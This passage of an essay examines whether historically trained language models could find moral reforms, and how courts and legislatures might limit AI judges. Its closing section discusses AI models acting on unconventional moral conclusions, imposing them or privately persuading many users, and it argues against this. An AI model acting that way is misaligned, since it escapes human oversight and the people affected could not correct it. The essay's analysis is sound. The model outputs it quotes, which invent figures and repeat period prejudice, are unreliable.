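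The model's training text would include the suffragists' writings, so it might simply repeat them. To rule this out, researchers could train a second model on the same text without the reformers' writings. If the second model still classified the exclusion of women as unjust, that would be strong evidence that a system can derive a reform from principles in the record. Yakura and colleagues suggest a similar design for a different purpose, in which two copies of a model continue training on text from 1930 to 1950, with the Second World War removed from one copy's text. They point out that researchers could not simply filter the war out, because nearly everything written in the period refers to it. Arguments about women's rights would be somewhat easier to remove, but opponents quoted them constantly.

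Agreement with reformers would not be enough for a good result, because reformers are often wrong. Many reformers of 1913 also wanted laws to sterilize people they considered unfit, and Indiana had passed one in 1907. A model that always agreed with these reformers would have supported both votes for women and forced sterilization, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell*. Researchers would therefore have to examine the model's reasons, including any false beliefs about heredity, and make moral judgments of their own.

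### What such models have shown so far

Models with historical cutoffs now include talkie, the 1913 model from Luo and colleagues, and Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on text with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. The most direct results about morality come from the materials that Yakura and colleagues prepared for their experiment on views of the past.

Researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. Talkie and GPT-5.5 each completed every sentence 25 times with a verdict, and the researchers generally chose each model's reference answer from the side it took most often. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12 questions. In Talkie's reference answers, the death penalty for murder was justifiable and marriage between people of different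 races was "unsuccessful".

These results show that the training cutoff greatly changes a model's moral verdicts, although the researchers chose contested questions and the models differ in more than their cutoffs. The results are weaker evidence that talkie reflects the opinion of its time. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first taken between 1936 and 1969, and talkie's answers matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five. Random guessing would match at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. The polls are also later than talkie's training text, so a mismatch could mean either that opinion had changed by the time of the poll or that talkie's answer was wrong about the opinion of its time.

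The participants' conversations with talkie are more suggestive. Many asked it about women, racial minorities or gay people, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not for particular groups. Frederick Douglass exposed the same contradiction in 1852. Talkie had learned both the principle and the exceptions, but the challenges came from twenty-first-century people. However, nobody had asked it to look for contradictions in its own views, so the conversations do not show whether it could find them.

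Prejudice can also take the form of an argument. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, the larger of two Polish models was given a phrase about Jews in Galicia and continued it in the style of a population study. It invented the figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines apart, 82,000 in the whole province. Researchers running the proposed test would need to check the facts a model relies on as well as its reasoning.

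None of these studies asked a model to name the wrongs of its own time and then compared its answers with those of reformers. The test would also be technically difficult to run today, because later text slips into the training data and the models are not very capable.

Later text is hard to keep out of a historical model's training data. When Luo and colleagues tested their 1913 model on historical events, they found that it had learned something about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library records that dated a long-running publication by its first year, which let volumes from decades later through the filter. Facts like this are easy to notice, but social values from after 1913 could enter the same way, and Luo and colleagues warn that these would be difficult to detect. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern influence. Talkie's developers, for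 example, used a modern model to rate its answers. Luo and colleagues limited this risk by allowing answers to use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of common words, so their method suits the test better.

The models are also weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues asked each model about events from before its cutoff, and talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of them. The better version of the team's own model did so for 6.2%. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, talkie was not especially strong at writing its own answers, though it beat GPT-4o at composing period passages.

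If such a model failed to condemn an accepted practice, it might just be bad at reasoning in general, so a failure would be less informative than a success. Developers cannot fix this simply by adding text, because the supply of old writing is finite. They could instead improve the model's reasoning by training it on logic and mathematics problems, which a program can check and which need not introduce modern moral opinions. If a model from 1913 could prove difficult theorems but still did not condemn denying women the vote, that would be much better evidence that skill in mathematics does not carry over to morality.

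## What limits would follow for courts, legislatures and AI developers

Even if a model trained on British writing up to 1913 had produced the conclusion that women should have the vote, election law would have stayed the same until Parliament changed it. People have to decide whether a model may impose any reforms it finds.

People who think prediction preserves the status quo would keep systems trained on past outcomes away from binding decisions, but they have less reason to object to a language model that drafts a bill. Among those who think reform needs someone who can be dissatisfied, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would rule out machine judges even for routine cases, while Delacroix would welcome tools that unsettle human judges. If the record contains its own criticism, machines can propose reforms, and Volokh would also let them decide most appeals. Those who want machines to assist people would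 allow almost any use that leaves the decision to a person. None of the four views rules out letting a machine suggest reforms to a legislature, because the legislature can vote them down.

### A right reform by the wrong person

In August 1861 General John C. Frémont declared martial law in Missouri and announced that the slaves of rebels there were free. President Lincoln overruled him. Lincoln explained in a letter that a general could use slaves' labor while the army needed it, but only lawmakers could decide the slaves' permanent status. He also feared that the order would drive Kentucky into the Confederacy.

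Almost everyone now agrees with Frémont that the slaves should have been free. Lincoln objected on grounds of legitimacy, meaning whether someone has the right to make a decision for others. Legitimacy matters because nobody can ensure that power goes only to people who will use it well. If generals could decide whether to free slaves, the answer would depend on which general was in charge. Henry Halleck, who took command in Missouri that November, ordered his troops to keep escaped slaves out of their camps.

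Lincoln's caution harmed enslaved people in Missouri, which did not abolish slavery until January 1865. Legitimacy is therefore not the only thing that matters, though it is a strong reason not to let machines impose reforms. It is not a reason to reject a reform because a machine produced it. Officials or lobbyists often draft bills, which become law when legislators vote for them.

Legislators do have to vote on how to meet a goal as well as on the goal itself. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal in which a few officials would set goals, such as cutting traffic accidents by 40%, and a system would write the rules to achieve them. The system might lower speed limits, ban teenage drivers or close roads through certain neighborhoods. Each option would burden different people, so a legislature that voted only on the 40% target would leave the contested choice to the system.

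### Judges make contested choices too

Valvoda and colleagues argue that automating common-law judges would still be ethically troubling even if machines were as good as people at making the contested moral and political choices involved in developing the law. They warn of three dangers.

Replacing many judges with one model would centralize power. England has 3,174 judicial posts, whose holders work separately and can check one another. Suppose each of five judges has a 20% chance of deciding a case wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Five copies of a model with the same error rate, all making the same mistakes, will be wrong 20% of the time. Human judges' mistakes are not really independent, as the seven-to-one vote in *Plessy* shows, so the actual advantage is smaller.

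A power cut or cyberattack could also stop every court that depends on the same system. A fast system could apply a bad new precedent to thousands of cases before anyone had time to challenge it.

The last is weak accountability, since it may be unclear whether the programmers, the company or the court should answer for a ruling. Keeping a human judge does not necessarily help, because the judge's presence can help shield the software from challenge. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant objected that secret risk-assessment software had contributed to his sentence and that he could not test its scientific validity, but he lost. According to Valvoda and colleagues, courts in such cases have relied on an identifiable judge's responsibility for the decision.

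One could reply that unelected judges already make contested moral choices. The justices who decided *Brown* were appointed for life. A legislature could also authorize a machine judge by statute and override its rulings, as Congress overrode the Supreme Court's reading of the Americans with Disabilities Act in 2008.

This reply defeats the simple objection that nobody elected the machine, but the worry about centralized power remains. Three presidents appointed the *Brown* justices over sixteen years, whereas a government could install one model in every court in a day. Using several independently developed systems would reduce this danger, and Valvoda and colleagues recommend a diversity of adjudicators, human or machine.

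They also argue that human judges experience the effects of the law they make, while a machine would not. This is less persuasive for the rulings that most needed reform, such as *Plessy*, where none of the justices would ever have had to sit in the train car reserved for black passengers.

Public opinion does not settle the matter either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges. Racial and ethnic minorities were more approving than the majority population, possibly because they have less confidence in human courts. If so, replacing judges with AI might make the courts seem more legitimate to some people and less legitimate to others.

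### Keeping the important cases for people

One proposal is to automate the lowest courts and have human judges hear appeals. This would save time on routine cases, and the judges would continue to develop the law. The proposal depends on being able to tell which cases are routine.

In 1961 Florida tried Clarence Gideon for breaking into a pool hall. He could not afford a lawyer and asked the court to appoint one. The judge refused, correctly applying a 1942 precedent that let states deny free lawyers to most defendants. Gideon defended himself, lost, and wrote to the Supreme Court from prison. In 1963 the Court overruled the precedent and held that states must provide lawyers for poor defendants facing serious charges. Gideon had a lawyer at his new trial, and the jury acquitted him.

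Anyone sorting cases by how unusual they were would have called Gideon's routine, because the charge was common and the law was settled. A developer could train a system on earlier cases that led to reform, but people can identify those cases only in hindsight. The system would learn to recognize similar cases, and the next one to lead to reform might look quite different.

Sorting cases by what is at stake would have worked better for Gideon, because he received a five-year sentence. Some British judges favor this approach. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen report on focus groups with 12 judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. One judge could accept an AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see a role for it in decisions to imprison someone or take children into care.

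But small cases can matter too. Homer Plessy faced a $25 fine or up to 20 days in jail, and Carmita Wood was asking for unemployment benefits. Wood appealed and lost, but the women who gave sexual harassment its name had met partly to help with her appeal. If a machine handled every small claim, courts would have to rely mostly on appeals to find cases like hers.

### Appeals, reviews, dissents and expiry dates

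Suppose software decides benefit claims and refuses nearly all of them. An appeal lets a claimant point out a wrong that no official was looking for. This works only if claimants know they can appeal, have the time and confidence to do so, and are heard by someone willing to disagree with the software.

The agency could also send a random sample of claims to human judges, who would decide them without seeing the software's answers. If judges now thought that 30% of claims deserved to succeed, they would grant about 60 in a sample of 200, and their disagreement with the software would be obvious. This would reveal a general change in judges' values even if nobody appealed.

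Random review is worse than appeals at finding rare wrongs. If only ten of the 10,000 claimants had a complaint like Wood's, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is about 18%. If each of the ten had a 10% chance of appealing, the chance that at least one would appeal is about 65%. A court therefore needs both random review and appeals. Even together, they are not enough when the reviewers share the software's mistake. In 1899, most judges reviewing a random sample of segregation cases would have agreed with software that upheld segregation.

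Scheduled retraining could use only the sampled decisions, since they come only from people. The software would then pick up some of the changes in human judges' values.

The software could also publish a dissent with each ruling, giving the best argument against it. Later courts could adopt one of these arguments, as the Supreme Court did with Justice Stevens's dissent in *Bowers*. But dissents attract attention partly because judges write them selectively and sign them. If the software produced ten thousand a year, the few worth reading would be hard to find. Publishing only the cases in which independently built systems reached different results would give reformers a shorter list, but it would leave out any case in which all the systems reached the same wrong result.

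Legislators can also set an expiry date, so that an automated rule lapses after, say, five years unless they renew it. Supporters of an outdated rule would then need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents need a majority to repeal it. This puts good rules at risk as well. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules, but the requirement initially lasted only five years, and Congress had to renew it four times. A safer design would let the software's authority expire while the law stayed in force, so that cases would return to human judges if legislators did nothing.

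### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. High-risk systems are legal, but they come with duties such as risk management, human oversight and registration, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

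Recital 61 of the act adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty by itself. Recital 61 also does not specify how much a judge must do for a decision to count as human-driven.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them for stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027, according to a Council statement (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The new date covers judicial AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

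The EU treats some tools for automating routine cases as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives two examples: software that drafts decisions in small claims, and a system for repetitive cases that finds similar past decisions and suggests wording based on their outcomes. The second system could easily repeat the 90 refusals in the example of 100 similar claims.

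Software that assigns cases by judges' workload and specialization is not high-risk, but the Commission says this could change if the software also assessed whether a case needed one judge or a panel. The Commission thereby recognizes that sorting cases can be a judicial decision. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists facts the draft missed can fall outside the high-risk rules. Such a tool is close to what supporters of assistance want, and it might have helped someone whose complaint did not fit the usual categories.

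### Arbitration with an AI draft

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the organization trained the system on its past construction awards and expert-labeled examples. It plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims.

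The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles a case only if both parties opt in. They check the system's summaries of their arguments and evidence, then it analyzes the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. Early cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*.

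The parties never see the draft award or the system's analysis of the main issues, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. Outside researchers cannot tell either unless the AAA publishes figures. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring signs, such as invented sources.

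Construction companies that choose a cheaper procedure are unlikely to suffer a great injustice. The larger risk to reform is that most disputes of some kind could move to arbitration. Arbitration awards do not bind later courts, so judges would then have fewer chances to develop the law on those disputes.

### What judges use and what they refuse

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. About a fifth formally banned their staff from using AI, and about a quarter had no official policy. Judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals court judges did, so the survey provides little evidence about the judges who do most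 to develop the law.

The most common use was legal research, which 30% of the judges reported. Many allowed AI for research but did not want it to draft opinions. "We make the decision," one wrote. "We write the opinions." But AI may still influence decisions when judges write the opinions themselves, because research determines which arguments they consider. Chief Justice Hughes used reasoning from an obscure 1914 railway case when he ruled for Lloyd Gaines. A tool that ranked cases by how often courts had followed them might have ranked that case low.

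The British judges also wanted to keep the work they considered central. Supreme Court justices said they write their own judgments, while one appellate judge called setting out the facts "extremely tedious" and saw a use for AI there. A judge who mostly hears trials considered finding the facts the main part of the job and wanted people to do it. Both views make sense, because an appeals court usually takes the facts from the court below. But Wood's case shows that a reform can depend on how someone first records the facts, so automating only the lower courts could deprive the higher courts of the evidence they need.

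Another judge described the job as noticing when "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going". Posner and Saran's experiments, in which models followed the law more closely than judges did, partly support this concern. Several participants also thought that people who lose a case accept the result more easily if a human judge has listened to them. But attitudes might change after 15 years of AI decisions elsewhere in life. Twelve judges cannot represent the whole profession, although Solovey and colleagues cite a representative survey in Portugal that found a similar mix of wariness about robot judges and enthusiasm for AI clerks.

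### What developers tell their models about ethics

AI developers have to decide how far a model may depart from accepted morality, and some publish their answers. Under the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it reasons about ethics but should keep a strong preference for conventional behavior. Anthropic does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's own mistakes or by those of the present time. But if a conclusion seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

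Anthropic hopes that if Claude ever understands a moral question better than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it too. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But Claude's constitution gives a higher priority, at least for now, to not undermining human oversight of AI.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, focuses on keeping models from pursuing their own aims. Under it, models should not steer users toward an agenda or appoint themselves enforcers of morality, but a user can still ask for the strongest case against an accepted norm. This fits the view that machines should assist human reformers, because the person decides what to question. Both documents state what the companies intend, which training may not fully achieve.

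Immanent criticism can usually avoid triggering Anthropic's warning sign, because it conflicts with people's practice more than with their basic values. This leaves room for reform even when an argument conflicts with what most people accept, as an argument for abolition did in Britain in 1700. A proposal that rejected the basic values themselves would have more trouble, even if it was right.

If models never act on unconventional moral conclusions, present errors will last longer and their victims will continue to suffer, as enslaved people in Missouri did. But some of those conclusions will be wrong. Many reformers of 1913 were as confident about forced sterilization as about votes for women, and a widely used model could act on such a mistake in many places at once. People can reject a bad argument more easily than they can undo a bad action. This is a reason to let models argue for reforms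 while people decide whether to adopt them.

This advantage shrinks if the arguments are hard to resist, as the chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests they may be. A model that privately urged the same conclusion on hundreds of millions of users could come close to imposing it, and cause lock-in if the conclusion was wrong. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing a model's unconventional arguments where critics can answer them, and by having the model raise them in private conversations only when they bear on the user's request. This rule would still have allowed a system processing benefit claims to ask Carmita Wood what her "personal reasons" were.
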